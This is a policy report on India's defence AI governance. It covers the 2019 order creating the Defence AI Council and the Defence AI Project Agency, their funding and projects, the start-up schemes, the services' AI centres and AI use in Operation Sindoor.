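# India's Defence AI Council and Defence AI Project Agency

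## What are the two bodies, and what powers and money were they given?

India's Ministry of Defence set up the Defence AI Council (DAIC) and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) to bring artificial intelligence into the armed forces. Both date from the ministry's four-page order of 8 February 2019, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019). The defence minister chairs the council, which sets policy. The civil servant who heads the ministry's Department of Defence Production also heads the agency, which runs projects and sets standards.

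The ministry frames defence policy and ensures that the three services (the Army, Navy and Air Force) carry it out. It is also responsible for state arms production and military research, according to a review of the 2026-27 defence budget by PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that studies legislation and public budgets. The Department of Defence Production (DDP) handles arms manufacture and the state-owned manufacturers, called defence public sector undertakings (DPSUs), such as Bharat Electronics. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) runs the government's defence laboratories. Each service has its own headquarters, and the joint Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS) coordinates all three.

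### The task force

DDP began by ordering the creation of a task force on AI and national security on 2 February 2018. Its chair was N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata business group. A minister's later reply to parliament, reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, gives March 2018 as the start, but the 2019 order cites the founding order by its February date. DDP's reasoning was partly commercial. The defence magazine FORCE quoted its view that AI is "a dual use technology" that can drive economic growth as well as confer military superiority, and that India had a strong pool of engineers to draw on.

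FORCE reported that the task force had 18 members, while GKToday's *N Chandrasekaran Task force constituted to study AI application in military* reported 17, perhaps leaving out the chairman. The members included Gulshan Rai, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the head of Bharat Electronics, and representatives of the three services, the space agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and the ministry. The academic members came from institutions such as the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and the Indian Institutes of Technology in Mumbai and Chennai.

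In March 2018, the Ministry of Defence described the task force's remit in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The task force was to study how AI could serve national security and defence, look at what other leading countries and other Indian agencies were doing, identify priorities and make recommendations. The minister expected uses in unmanned aircraft, robotics, decision support and logistics. Research of the kind DRDO does was already under way, including software to manage and summarise intelligence reports and a system of cooperating robots.

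By May the aims had grown. FII News' *Minister sets goals for Task Force* (2018) lists a "tactical deterrent in the region", support for peaceful and commercial uses, a check on non-state actors, and the mitigation of "catastrophic risk". The government's later summary of the recommendations includes nothing that matches the last goal. The closest provision in the 2019 order is a duty of ethical and safety review, which does not mention catastrophe.

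Chandrasekaran's group gave its final report to the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, on 30 June 2018, less than five months after it started. According to NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018), the group had consulted officers of the three services and the Coast Guard, as well as state-owned defence companies and ordnance factories. The group wanted India to become a significant power in defence AI across aviation, naval and land systems, and in cyber, nuclear and biological warfare. It also urged the ministry to work with start-ups and commercial industry, since private firms did most of the country's AI work.

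The March 2022 reply that Indian Defence Industries carries gives the main recommendations in more detail:

- make AI strategy part of defence strategy;
- create the DAIC and the DAIPA;
- write a framework for managing military data, with a data management office and officer;
- enlarge the existing data centres and set up a centrally supported network of test beds, where developers can try systems out;
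- agree rules for working with industry and start-ups, including on intellectual property;
- teach AI in all defence training centres;
- set aside Rs 1,000 crore a year for five years. A crore is ten million, so this meant ten billion rupees annually.

### The order of February 2019

The Ministry of Defence took a little over seven months to turn this into an order. Clause 2.1 of the order sets up the DAIC. The defence minister heads the council, which includes the chiefs of the three services, the Defence Secretary, the head of DRDO, the ministry's financial adviser, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the chief of HQ IDS. The Secretary for Defence Production is the member secretary, who in Indian committees normally handles the agenda and papers. The council also includes "eminent representatives" of industry and academia, but the clause does not specify their names, number of seats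 or terms of office.

The council has seven duties. It is to make AI adoption part of defence strategy and direct the overall effort. It guides the services on data sharing, since developers can train models only on data they are allowed to see, and it guides partnerships with industry. It reviews recommendations on acquiring technology and start-ups. It must also "review the ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage of AI in defence", and work with other government institutions and industry to set policies that deter misuse.

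Responsibility for ethical review sits at the top of the ministry rather than in a laboratory. But the clause sets no criteria for the review, doesn't specify when in a project it must happen, and gives no express power to stop a system that fails. India issued official criteria for trustworthy military AI, the ETAI framework, only in October 2024.

Under the same clause, the council meets twice a year, and more often if needed. Its duties are almost all guiding and reviewing, so its authority comes from who attends. A minister and three service chiefs can quickly settle a dispute over data that their staffs could carry on for years. If they do not meet, little in the text requires anyone else to settle it.

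Clause 3 requires nearly every organisation under the ministry, from the services and the Coast Guard to DRDO's laboratories and the DPSUs, to embed AI in its strategies. The wording is that they "shall" do so "in an appropriate manner", with no deadline and no test of what counts as appropriate. Under clause 4, every defence training centre is to work out what AI teaching it needs and offer it. Service headquarters are to sponsor suitable candidates for diplomas, master's degrees and doctorates, and the ministry encourages personnel to take internships and sabbaticals at leading AI companies.

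Clause 5 covers money, and clause 6 creates the DAIPA. The Secretary for Defence Production heads the agency *ex officio*, with DDP's Additional Secretary as member secretary. The other members are three representatives of the service headquarters and members from HQ IDS, the DPSUs, DRDO, industry and academia.

The agency has more duties than the council, and they are much closer to engineering. It chooses a preferred "technology stack", a common set of hardware, software and tools for developers across the defence establishment. It adopts standards for developing and delivering AI projects and adapts the standard procedures to them. It reviews how projects rank against one another, whether for components, sub-systems or complete systems, and how developers receive milestone funding, with each new instalment following the completion of a defined stage. It checks that projects arrive on time,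 on budget and at good quality, and reviews with users how to extend the use of systems that work. It also monitors the supply of talent and gives incentives for adding AI to existing equipment where there is a clear benefit.

The agency also writes two policies on working with private firms. One covers intellectual property, including who owns a model that a company has trained on military data. The other covers how to choose and contract with "strategic industry partners".

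Milestone funding is probably the strongest of the listed powers, because a body that can withhold an instalment can enforce a standard. But it applies only to money the agency has a say over. Neither body was given the power to buy weapons, so an AI system successfully developed in a DAIPA project still needs a buyer. Weapons purchases are approved elsewhere. For example, PRS notes that the Defence Acquisition Council, which the defence minister also chairs, approved the purchase of 114 Rafale fighters in February 2026.

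Despite its name, the agency looks on paper like a committee. The order provides for no full-time head, no staff and no office, and its distribution list is addressed to "All Members of the Committee". Neither body has to publish anything, including minutes, accounts or a list of projects. The Secretary who leads the agency is also member secretary of the council that is supposed to guide it, and heads the department in charge of the DPSUs, whose AI projects the agency reviews. One official can therefore carry a decision from the council to a factory. But it also means that when a DPSU project runs late, the agency reviewing it is led by the official who oversees the DPSU and serves as the council's secretary.

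The order has no separate clause for two of the task force's proposals, the data management office and the network of test beds. It refers in general terms to "implementation of all recommendations", and the services later wrote data policies and appointed data management officers, as the minister told parliament in March 2022. The test beds are harder to trace. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) prints the ministry's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, which lists the changes and investments that India still needed in defence AI, including "plans built on DAIC/DAIPA". The first item on the list is a classified data and computing backbone, and the second is national test ranges for AI and autonomy. The task force had asked for much the same things some eight years earlier.

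In that evidence, the ministry also described the agency more narrowly than clause 6 does. It said the DAIPA brings the service headquarters and the DPSUs together to identify uses and take up projects, and deals with data sharing, data analysis and infrastructure. It did not mention standards, intellectual property or milestone payments. The ministry was answering a question about training models on officers' experience, so it may not have been giving a full description, but its answer suggests the agency is more a go-between than a regulator of projects.

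### The money

Clause 5 mentions Rs 100 crore twice, which has caused lasting confusion. Under clause 5.1, each service headquarters earmarks Rs 100 crore a year for five years from its own budget to develop AI applications. Under clause 5.2, the ministry allocates another Rs 100 crore a year for five years to the DAIPA for projects, infrastructure, data preparation and training. Clause 5.3 allows the DAIC to review and adjust these sums.

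| | Rs crore a year | Rs crore over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Task force's request | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Army, Navy and Air Force, 100 each | 300 | 1,500 |
| DAIPA | 100 | 500 |
| Total under the order | 400 | 2,000 |

So the order provided for at most 40 per cent of what the task force had asked for, and only the agency's Rs 100 crore could have been new money. The services already had their Rs 300 crore, and spending it on AI meant spending less on something else.

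Later accounts tend to report either the DAIPA's allocation or the services' own earmarks, but not both. In August 2022 a minister told parliament that DDP "has earmarked Rs 100 crore per year for AI projects for Armed Forces", in a reply published as the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). The reply fairly describes the DAIPA's allocation but omits the services' earmarks, so a reader who has not seen the order will take Rs 100 crore for the total. OpenGov Asia, a site covering government technology, converted the sum to 12.6 million US dollars. Firstpost's *How is India ramping up use of AI in the military* correctly gives the DAIPA 12 million dollars a year, but dates the council to 2022, three years too late. Accounts based on clause 5.1 instead report Rs 100 crore for each service, which is also correct but refers to the services' earmarks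 rather than the DAIPA's allocation.

Rs 400 crore is about 0.06 per cent of India's defence spending in a year. The order does not name the first financial year of the earmark, but the five years probably ran from April 2019 to March 2024. PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2025-26 Analysis* (2025) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that India's military spending in 2023 was 84 billion dollars. At the 2022 exchange rate, Rs 400 crore is about 50 million dollars, or 0.06 per cent of that estimate. It is also 0.06 per cent of total defence spending in 2024-25, which PRS's tables put at Rs 636,003 crore, though the earmark would have covered that year only if it began a year late.

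These totals include salaries and pensions, which were not available for software, so the modernisation budget, Rs 80,959 crore in 2019-20, is a fairer comparison. The four earmarks together equal half of one per cent of it. In January 2019, a month before the order, the government told parliament that one DRDO laboratory had approval for a Rs 73.9 crore project to apply AI to signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of electronic emissions, according to Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019). The DAIPA's allocation for a whole year would have paid for one such project, with about a quarter left over.

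The task force's own figure is the best argument that this funding is too little. Parliament's defence committee has argued more broadly for research funding. In December 2025 it called for adequate research budgets and counted AI among the emerging fields of warfare, as Bhattacharjya (2025) reported in *Defence R&D*. In March 2026 it asked for a separate budget head for research in critical technologies, with extra money later in the year if the ministry needed it, according to the Lokmat Times (2026). A separate head would also let outsiders see what the ministry had set aside and what it had spent.

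The government does not seem to have responded publicly to the criticism that the AI earmark is too small. It has responded to the broader demand that defence receive a fixed 3 per cent of national output. According to PRS's summary, the Finance Ministry says allocations depend on how fast departments spend, what they already owe and what the government can afford.

The accounts of the period give some support to both sides. In 2019-20, payments due on contracts already signed came to Rs 113,667 crore, well above the whole modernisation budget, so a service seeking Rs 100 crore of equipment money for AI had to compete with existing bills. The Army had more flexibility in its revenue budget, which covers running costs. Figures obtained by the Standing Committee on Defence show that it was initially allocated Rs 145,786 crore for 2020-21 and spent Rs 139,903 crore, a difference of almost sixty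 times its AI earmark. Revenue money cannot simply be moved to equipment, and the pandemic made 2020-21 an unusual year, but the Army had some room to pay for more data preparation or training if it wanted to.

Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, emphasises institutional habits more than funding. In *AI in Modern Warfare*, Joshi (2026) argues that the procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a risk-averse culture continue to slow adoption. If Joshi is right, part of a full Rs 1,000 crore a year might have gone unspent. Figures on how much of the Rs 400 crore the ministry and the services used would help test this.

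The ministers' replies of March and August 2022 give no figure for what the DAIPA or the services spent under clause 5, and the defence chapter of the 2026 committee report gives no sum for either body. The August 2022 reply uses the word "earmarked", which describes an intention to spend. No public record shows the DAIC using its power under clause 5.3 to raise or cut the amounts.

No public notice of any council meeting has come to light either, though at two a year the council should have held about fifteen by the end of 2026. It may have met regularly without announcing it, since defence ministries have reasons to keep such meetings quiet, but the Indian ministry does publicise comparable ones. *Sanjay Seth Chaired the 15th DITCC Meeting in New Delhi* (5 Dariya News, 2026) reports that Seth, the junior defence minister, chaired the fifteenth meeting of the Defence Information Technology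 Consultative Committee in June 2026. HQ IDS runs the committee, whose agenda included Indian-made chips and operating systems.

It is unclear what happened to the earmark after its five years ended. The public record shows no renewal, and none of the newer sums has a stated connection with it. Bhattacharjya reported in December 2025 that the ministry had set up a "future warfare fund" within the armed forces. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) described talks in April between the ministry and Indian start-ups, including the language-model company Sarvam, about a military AI centre that would receive Rs 300 crore, three times the DAIPA's old annual allocation. Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) reported that Sarvam signed a five-year agreement in October to build AI applications for all three services. The agreement is with HQ IDS, which has a seat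 on both of the 2019 bodies but chairs neither.

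## What has been built, and by whom?

Indian ministers usually report progress in military AI by counting the projects of the state-owned DPSUs. DRDO's laboratories develop other systems, and soldiers have built some too. Start-ups make prototypes under Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), a DDP scheme that offers small firms grants and first orders.

### A roadmap for each manufacturer

After the task force reported, the ministry finalised an AI roadmap for each DPSU. The ministry told the Standing Committee on Defence that the firms were to create AI products suited to the equipment they already make and to set aside money for the work (*Demands for Grants (2026-27)*, 2026). So a shipyard works on engine monitoring and weld inspection, and an aircraft manufacturer works on cockpit and maintenance software. The DPSUs carry out the projects with industry partners and institutions such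 as the Indian Institutes of Technology.

The older DPSUs fund research from their own resources, which vary widely. In 2024-25, Bharat Electronics spent Rs 1,472 crore on research of all kinds, nearly fifteen times the DAIPA's yearly allocation, while Hindustan Shipyard spent Rs 2.5 crore. A ministry official told the committee that, apart from three or four leading firms, these companies had worked with technology from DRDO or abroad and had invested little in their own research.

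The government has given three counts of the AI projects. The first two were in replies to parliament, in March 2022 (carried by Indian Defence Industries) and August 2022 (published by the Press Information Bureau). The latest is in the defence committee's report of March 2026.

| Date | Projects identified or planned | Finished | Share | Official word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 61 | 26 | 43% | "completed" |
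| August 2022 | 70 | 40 | 57% | "completed" |
| March 2026 | 129 | 97 or 91 | 75% or 71% | "developed" |

The count rose by 14 in the four months between the first two replies, or about 3.5 a month. Over the next three and a half years it rose by at most 57, or about 1.3 a month. The early projects may have been easier. The firms also had a reason to hurry in mid-2022, because the ministry was about to publicly launch AI products.

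The same report gives two product counts for 2026, 97 in the ministry's evidence and 91 in the committee's own observations, and does not explain the difference. The 129 projects were planned "up to March 2026", so at least 32 were unfinished as that period ended.

Neither 2022 reply defines "completed" or states whether any product had entered service. The 2026 wording is no clearer, since a firm can develop a product without selling it. Many of the benefits the ministry listed for the committee are also internal to the factories: quicker detection of defects, less downtime, shorter procurement and a better human resources function. The committee praised the work and hoped for more AI in defence, but did not ask in its recommendation on the subject how many of the products the armed forces use.

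The catalogue that DDP published for the 2022 launch is the best guide to what "completed" meant. It contains 36 products from DPSUs, which falls between the counts of 26 completed projects in March and 40 in August, so the catalogue probably lists mostly the same projects. If so, "completed" projects ranged from software at a naval analysis centre to a preliminary study of a tool steel.

### The 75 products of July 2022

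The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products at the ministry's first AI in Defence symposium in July 2022, OpenGov Asia reported. India was about to mark 75 years of independence, which probably explains the number. The catalogue from the Department of Defence Production gives most products a page or two, names the developer and often adds a contact address. It is partly a sales brochure, and two of the Army's entries include long lists of countries that might buy the products.

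The DPSUs' 36 products make up almost half of the total, and Bharat Electronics alone has 21. Private companies have 18. They range from Bharat Forge, a large engineering group, to small firms such as Zuppa, which makes drone autopilots. The armed services developed 15 themselves: 13 by the Army, one by the Navy and one by the Coast Guard. DRDO has six. The Air Force has none, although several of the products are for its aircraft. These credits are slightly simplified, since the Navy built its unmanned boat with Bharat Electronics, and Goa Shipyard developed its engine monitor with the software company Infosys.

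The larger of the sixteen categories cover robotics, surveillance and command systems, monitoring, manufacturing and maintenance, and speech analysis. Others cover cyber security, logistics, perimeter security, simulators, smart cities and "lethal autonomous weapon systems".

Some of the products were already in use. Bharat Electronics had supplied the Navy's Information Management and Analysis Centre with Sangraha, a system for monitoring shipping that replaced software from the American company Raytheon. One of its functions flags vessels that leave the standard route or depart from the normal course or speed. It divides the sea into nested regions and uses past traffic to estimate the usual positions, courses and speeds in each. In 2022 the Coast Guard was still installing the same function in its chain of coastal sensors.

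Another Bharat Electronics product labels patches of black-and-white satellite images as water, forest, bare land or built-up areas. Because the images have no colour, it relies on texture, and it can classify patches as small as 15 by 15 pixels. The company has deployed it in the Battlefield Surveillance System, where it helps staff notice changes along the border.

The company's voice software had reached only a pilot site, a naval signals intelligence station at Jamnagar on the west coast. It identifies the speaker, language and dialect in intercepted audio and picks out keywords. An analyst can then trace one person's voice across many recordings and work out who belongs to a network.

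Hindustan Aeronautics had fitted its voice command system to only one aircraft, the Hawk-i. A pilot in combat has to fly, watch several sensors and press buttons at the same time. The system recognises spoken commands over cockpit noise of 110 decibels, about as loud as a jackhammer, and sends a code to the mission computer, which tunes the radio or changes the display. The company proposed fitting the system to the upgraded Su-30 fighter and to the AMCA, India's planned stealth fighter.

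The Army's Silent Sentry is a much simpler device, a 3D-printed robot that slides along a rail on a border fence. It carries an off-the-shelf infrared camera with a night-time range of 30 metres. Software on a linked computer sounds an alarm when it detects a person, then compares the person's face with a database. The robot can patrol a 300-metre stretch for about four hours before returning to its charger. The entry describes what the robot could do for the border but does not name anywhere it was in use.

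Other entries were further from service. Bharat Electronics had software to infer an enemy air formation's plan from its movements. The software "shall be implemented" in the Air Force's air defence network. Mishra Dhatu Nigam, a maker of special metals, had done preliminary studies on using machine learning to design alloys. Several products have little to do with fighting: a system to predict equipment failures on the Delhi Metro, an alarm for elephants on railway lines, a water sprinkler for opencast mines, and a chatbot that answers shipyard employees' questions about human resources rules.

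The figure of 75 counts the items the ministry chose to exhibit, and it's a poor measure of military capability. There is still a fair case for including some of the civilian work, since a shipyard that inspects welds faster can deliver warships sooner.

The department does not seem to have published a follow-up on which of the 75 the services bought. At least one, DRDO's Face Recognition System under Disguise, has reappeared. It matches faces in low-resolution surveillance footage despite masks, wigs, false beards or sunglasses. ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens' crime risk* (2026) reports that the defence ministry included it in evidence to parliament's information technology committee, this time for use at "sensitive locations". The account, published nearly four years after the launch, did not give the number of sites.

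### DRDO's laboratories

DRDO has three laboratories dedicated to AI, according to the August 2022 reply. One of them, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR) in Bengaluru, also supports start-ups and runs workshops for DRDO's scientists. The other two, one for AI in general and one for "cognitive technologies", belong to a group called Young Scientist Laboratories. DRDO has also issued guidelines for AI projects, and its laboratories that develop whole systems have formed AI groups to add AI features to all their products.

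That aim matters because other organisations depend on DRDO's designs. A ministry official told the Standing Committee on Defence that Bharat Electronics and Hindustan Aeronautics do supplementary research on major equipment, but that "the main job is being done by DRDO".

The cognitive technologies laboratory worked on a radar listed in the 2022 catalogue. A conventional radar sends out pulses of a fixed design and applies fixed rules to the echoes. The laboratory used neural networks to pick out targets and estimate their direction, and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to adapt the transmitted signal to conditions. The radar also has a filter for tracking ballistic missiles. Another DRDO product, a helmet for fighting inside buildings, has a sensor that builds a 3D map and marks doors and windows. The helmet locates the soldier to within a metre without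 satellite navigation and sends the position to a command centre ten times a second.

CAIR's best-documented work is a medical tool, ATMAN AI, which it built during the pandemic to classify chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or pneumonia. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology notes that CAIR developed it from a limited number of sample images.

DRDO's Rs 73.9 crore signals intelligence project has no publicly known results. The closest DRDO entry in the catalogue is a general deep-learning toolkit whose uses include analysing speech in intercepted radio traffic, but the entry does not link it to that project. The Army had written its own program to classify intercepts from the western border and combine them into one intelligence picture, and Bharat Electronics had its voice software at Jamnagar. So by 2022 at least three organisations had AI tools for intercepted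 communications. The DAIPA is responsible for ranking such projects, but no public document compares these.

DRDO's more recent projects are more closely related to weapons. In the evidence that ThePrint reported in March 2026, DRDO said it was developing AI for autonomous underwater vehicles that detect and classify targets, and that it had tested AI in missile applications.

### From a problem to an order

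DDP launched iDEX in April 2018, while the task force was still at work. Under the scheme, start-ups compete to solve military problems. One example is an underwater camera that Commodore S. K. Singh, who heads the Navy's Technology Development Acceleration Cell, described in November 2026 in Business Standard's *India's armed forces turn to startups to build battlefield tech at speed* (2026).

First, a service identifies something it cannot do and writes a problem statement. Singh's cell looks for such gaps in the Navy. In this case the problem was seeing in muddy water, which hides objects from an ordinary camera. iDEX then opens the problem to applicants, and the winner signs a development contract. By early 2026 iDEX and its newer offshoot for critical technologies, ADITI, had opened 566 problem statements and signed 545 contracts.

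Next, a grant helps pay for a prototype. The Navy had asked for a camera that used AI to improve visibility. While developing it together, the start-up and the Navy added an echo sounder, a sonar and a metal detector. Sound travels well through muddy water, and a metal detector can find objects that cameras and sonar miss, so the added sensors made up for weaknesses that better image software could not fix.

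Once the service has validated the product, the firm can move to a pilot order and finally to a regular purchase. iDEX offers minimum quantities for pilot orders, which gives a start-up some idea of what it might sell if the prototype works. The Navy took the combined underwater system into service, and Singh called it world-class. The start-up later adapted the technology for an autonomous underwater vehicle that can operate for long periods.

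Induction into service is much stronger evidence than a project being described as "completed". But the published account includes no price, number of units or test results, and Singh was praising a project his own service had sponsored.

Few iDEX projects have reached procurement. The ministry reported 43 procurement contracts worth Rs 2,229 crore, about one for every thirteen development contracts. Many prototypes are still in development, and ADITI began only in March 2024, so this ratio is not a failure rate. The figures cover all kinds of technology. iDEX (2026) lists a remotely operated firefighting robot from Swadeshi Empresa among products with procurement orders, and also describes protective suits for firefighters. The number of AI products among the 43 is not public.

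The average procurement contract is worth about Rs 52 crore, a large sum for a start-up, but all 43 contracts together equal only 1.6 per cent of what the ministry reserved for buying equipment from Indian industry in 2026-27. The ministry has asked for a further Rs 4,385 crore to extend iDEX and ADITI for five years. That is about Rs 877 crore a year, nearly nine times the DAIPA's old allocation, so iDEX now looks like a much bigger source of government money for new military technology than the DAIPA.

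### From prototype to production

The weak point of this process is large-scale production. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, Vipin Yadav, deputy programme director of iDEX, said that having a product ready "doesn't mean we will be able to deliver it in huge numbers". Singh added that grants alone may not be enough to set up a production line.

A grant can pay a few engineers to make one working device. To make two hundred, the firm must buy parts, equip a workshop and hire staff months before the customer pays. A young company has few buildings or machines to offer a bank as security, and it has little reason to expand when an armed service needs only a small first batch.

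The Defence Acquisition Procedure, the ministry's rulebook for buying equipment, tries to ease this. Its incentives apply to start-ups that work with iDEX or with DRDO's Technology Development Fund, as long as their contracts total no more than Rs 250 crore. According to Business Standard, these firms can:

- use their intellectual property as collateral;
- receive an advance of up to 15 per cent of the base contract value;
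- have all their raw material costs paid against invoices or committed purchases;
- in some cases avoid liquidated damages, the penalties fixed in advance for breaches such as late delivery.

On an average iDEX purchase, the advance would be nearly Rs 8 crore. Together with the payments for materials, that could fund much of a hardware maker's first production run. The rules help a software company less, because it spends mainly on engineers and computing and buys few raw materials. They also don't solve the hardest commercial problem, which is winning an order, since an advance helps only a firm that already has one.

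One answer is to sell to other customers, which the services allow for products with civilian uses. Singh cited a firefighting robot, probably the one on iDEX's list, which was developed with a grant of Rs 1.5 crore. All three services and some oil and gas companies have since ordered it. A program that analyses enemy radio intercepts has no civilian market, so its developer depends entirely on repeat military orders.

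Larger projects can use the procedure's "Make" routes. Under Make-I, the government pays up to 70 per cent of a prototype's cost, capped at Rs 250 crore per developer. Under Make-II, companies pay for development themselves, and the successful firm with the lowest price is assured of orders. The ministry told the defence committee that it had approved 146 Make projects in principle, but gave no separate figure for AI.

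Delay is a further difficulty, especially for AI, since a model that did well in trials may be outdated by the time a service receives it. The defence committee argued in March 2026 that any procurement procedure should include a delivery timeline because technology is changing so fast, according to Lokmat Times' *Defence procurement procedure should have timeline for delivery* (2026).

Yadav advised developers to build small models for particular surveillance and decision-making tasks rather than pursue larger ones. The Army's wearable Mandarin translator, from the 2022 catalogue, is that kind of product. It weighs 80 to 100 grams, works without a network and translates speech in three to four seconds. Even small models need realistic trials, and Wing Commander Gaddam Sandeep, who commands the Air Force's Regional Aerospace Innovation Division in Bengaluru, called for centralised testing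 facilities. He also called for links between start-ups and established aerospace companies, which already have factories.

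## How do the armed services adopt AI, and who steers them?

The Army, Navy and Air Force adopt AI mainly through their own technical branches. They have separate AI centres and computers, and serving officers have written some of the software.

### A centre for each service

The Army set up an AI centre in January 2022 at the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering in Madhya Pradesh. The centre does research alongside a quantum computing laboratory. In August 2022, OpenGov Asia reported that the centre oversaw more than 140 deployments of emerging technology, not all of them AI.

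A second centre, the Indian Army AI Incubation Centre, opened in Bengaluru in December 2024. According to Machinist's *Indian Army launches AI Incubation Centre in Bengaluru* (2024), Army personnel run it, and Bharat Electronics supplies the infrastructure and IT support. It focuses mainly on surveillance, decision support, autonomous platforms and predictive maintenance (spotting a failing part before it breaks).

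The Bengaluru centre has a one-petaflop supercomputer from the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a government research body. It can do a thousand trillion calculations a second, which is modest by current standards. If that rating refers to the low-precision arithmetic used in AI work, the machine roughly matches a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. If it refers to the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific computing, the machine equals perhaps 15 to 30 H100s. Either way, the Army could use it to train a model that finds vehicles in drone footage, but not to build a competitive large language model.

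The Air Force opened its AI centre on 10 July 2022 at Rajokri, on the edge of Delhi, the day before the ministry launched its 75 AI products. The centre is part of UDAAN, the Unit for Digitisation, Automation, Artificial Intelligence and Application Networking. A ministry release, carried in Indian Bureaucracy's *MoD* (2022), describes a shared platform for data analysis, language processing and deep learning that runs on servers with graphics processors (GPUs). The then Air Force chief told FORCE in an interview, *Chief of Air Staff Air Chief Marshal Vivek Ram Chaudhari*, that the service was embedding AI in all its "war fighting processes" and that surveillance and reconnaissance were among the early areas.

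Less is publicly known about the Navy's use of AI. In January 2020 it set up a laboratory for AI and big data at INS Valsura, its electrical training school in Jamnagar. The Navy's shipping analysts use Sangraha, the Bharat Electronics monitoring system. NiftyTrader (2026), an investors' site and a weak source on military matters, mentions a naval AI system called TRIDENT-SAMUDRA that was shown at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, but does not describe what the system does.

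The Army dominated that summit. Joshi noted that the other two services' AI work was barely visible there, though he doubted they were inactive. The Air Force has programs to identify enemy aircraft and predict what they will do, and has ordered 200 AI-enabled swarm attack drones from Veda Aeronautics, a Delhi company. The Army acquired its own attack swarm in February 2023, with support from a different start-up, NewSpace Research and Technologies.

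### The committees in between

Senior officers sit on the DAIC and the DAIPA. Below them, a tri-service AI working group and AI sub-committees link the services to the two bodies. The government does not appear to have published the working group's or sub-committees' membership, meeting dates or decisions.

The data management officers, whose appointment the minister reported to parliament in March 2022, have a clearer purpose. An engineer who wants to predict engine failures needs years of maintenance logs, and someone has to decide whether the logs are secret, who may see them and in what format to release them. Within one service, a data officer can make those decisions. It is less clear what happens when a naval team wants Air Force radar recordings. The DAIC is responsible for guiding data sharing, but no published rule obliges one service's data officer to answer another's request.

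### Operation Sindoor

On 7 May 2025, India began Operation Sindoor by attacking nine sites in Pakistan that it associated with terrorist groups, in retaliation for a terrorist attack the month before. Four days of air and missile strikes followed before a ceasefire (Tarapore, 2026, *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*).

Most of what is public about AI in the conflict comes from a briefing in October 2025 by Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had been the Army's Director General of Information Systems during the fighting. ANI reported that he counted 23 applications built in-house. The main systems in the published accounts are:

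| System | Stated function |
|---|---|
| Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS) | Brings together electronic intelligence, then identifies and ranks threats |
| Trinetra | Works with Project Sanjay, the Army's battlefield surveillance system, to give commanders a common picture |
| Predictive model | Combines historical data with live feeds to estimate Pakistani military movements |
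| Weather tools | Forecast conditions for long-range strikes |

Live data from sensors, drones, radars and satellites reached the commander on a single screen, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. Sahni also claimed, according to News Arena India, that the Army had modified the electronic intelligence application "in record time" during the operation to suit the different agencies using it. This would be a real advantage of in-house software in a four-day war, since an outside supplier might not have agreed to the change before the ceasefire.

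Sahni's best-known claim is that the modelling and live feeds achieved 94 per cent accuracy. ThePrint quoted the figure, and The Tribune applied it to hitting targets in its headline, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*. But the published accounts do not state what the Army measured. The figure could be the share of units found where the model predicted, the share of objects correctly identified or the share of weapons that hit.

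Suppose a system examines 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are rocket launchers, and correctly classifies 94 per cent of both the launchers and the other vehicles. It finds about 19 of the launchers but also flags about 59 other vehicles, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false. An officer could still use the list to decide where to look, but could not safely fire at everything on it.

News outlets also disagree about the data. ThePrint and The Tribune reported that the Army used 26 years of records to track Pakistani military movements, while Business Today described 26 years of weather data used for long-range targeting. Both datasets may exist, or a reporter may have merged two parts of the briefing.

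All these claims about the Army's performance rest on official statements, mostly by the officer who ran the directorate responsible, and no independent evaluation is public. The same is true of an earlier case. At the February 2026 summit, Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, head of the Strategic Forces Command, said the Army had used predictive AI tools against Chinese attempts to overwhelm Indian positions at Yangtse, near Tawang, in December 2022. Until then, Joshi writes, observers had assumed that the warning of these attempts came from the United States.

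Captain K. S. Vikramaditya, a serving naval officer, writes in the 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Modern Warfare* that Indian targeting still relies on people following fixed rules and that India has no AI-assisted capability to nominate targets. Vikramaditya counts Akashteer and IACCS, the air defence control systems of the Army and the Air Force, among the systems that cannot adapt to ambiguous threats.

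Both officers could be right if the Army's software estimated where Pakistani units were and people then compiled the target lists. AI would then have supported targeting, as Sahni described, without automatically nominating targets, which is what Vikramaditya has in mind. Alternatively, Vikramaditya, a naval captain, may not have known everything the Army had built, which would suggest that the services share little with each other.

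### The turn to Indian-built language models

At the same briefing, Sahni said a large language model made for the military would be working within six months (by about April 2026), according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). The Army does not seem to have announced that it met that date.

Officials and researchers want Indian-built models mainly because they fear dependence on foreign ones. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, objects that India runs open-source language models on Western cloud services, and calls for a fully independent national cloud. The argument grew stronger in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the company's refusal to allow its Claude model to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. If a government relies on a foreign company's model, that company or its home government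 may limit what the government can do.

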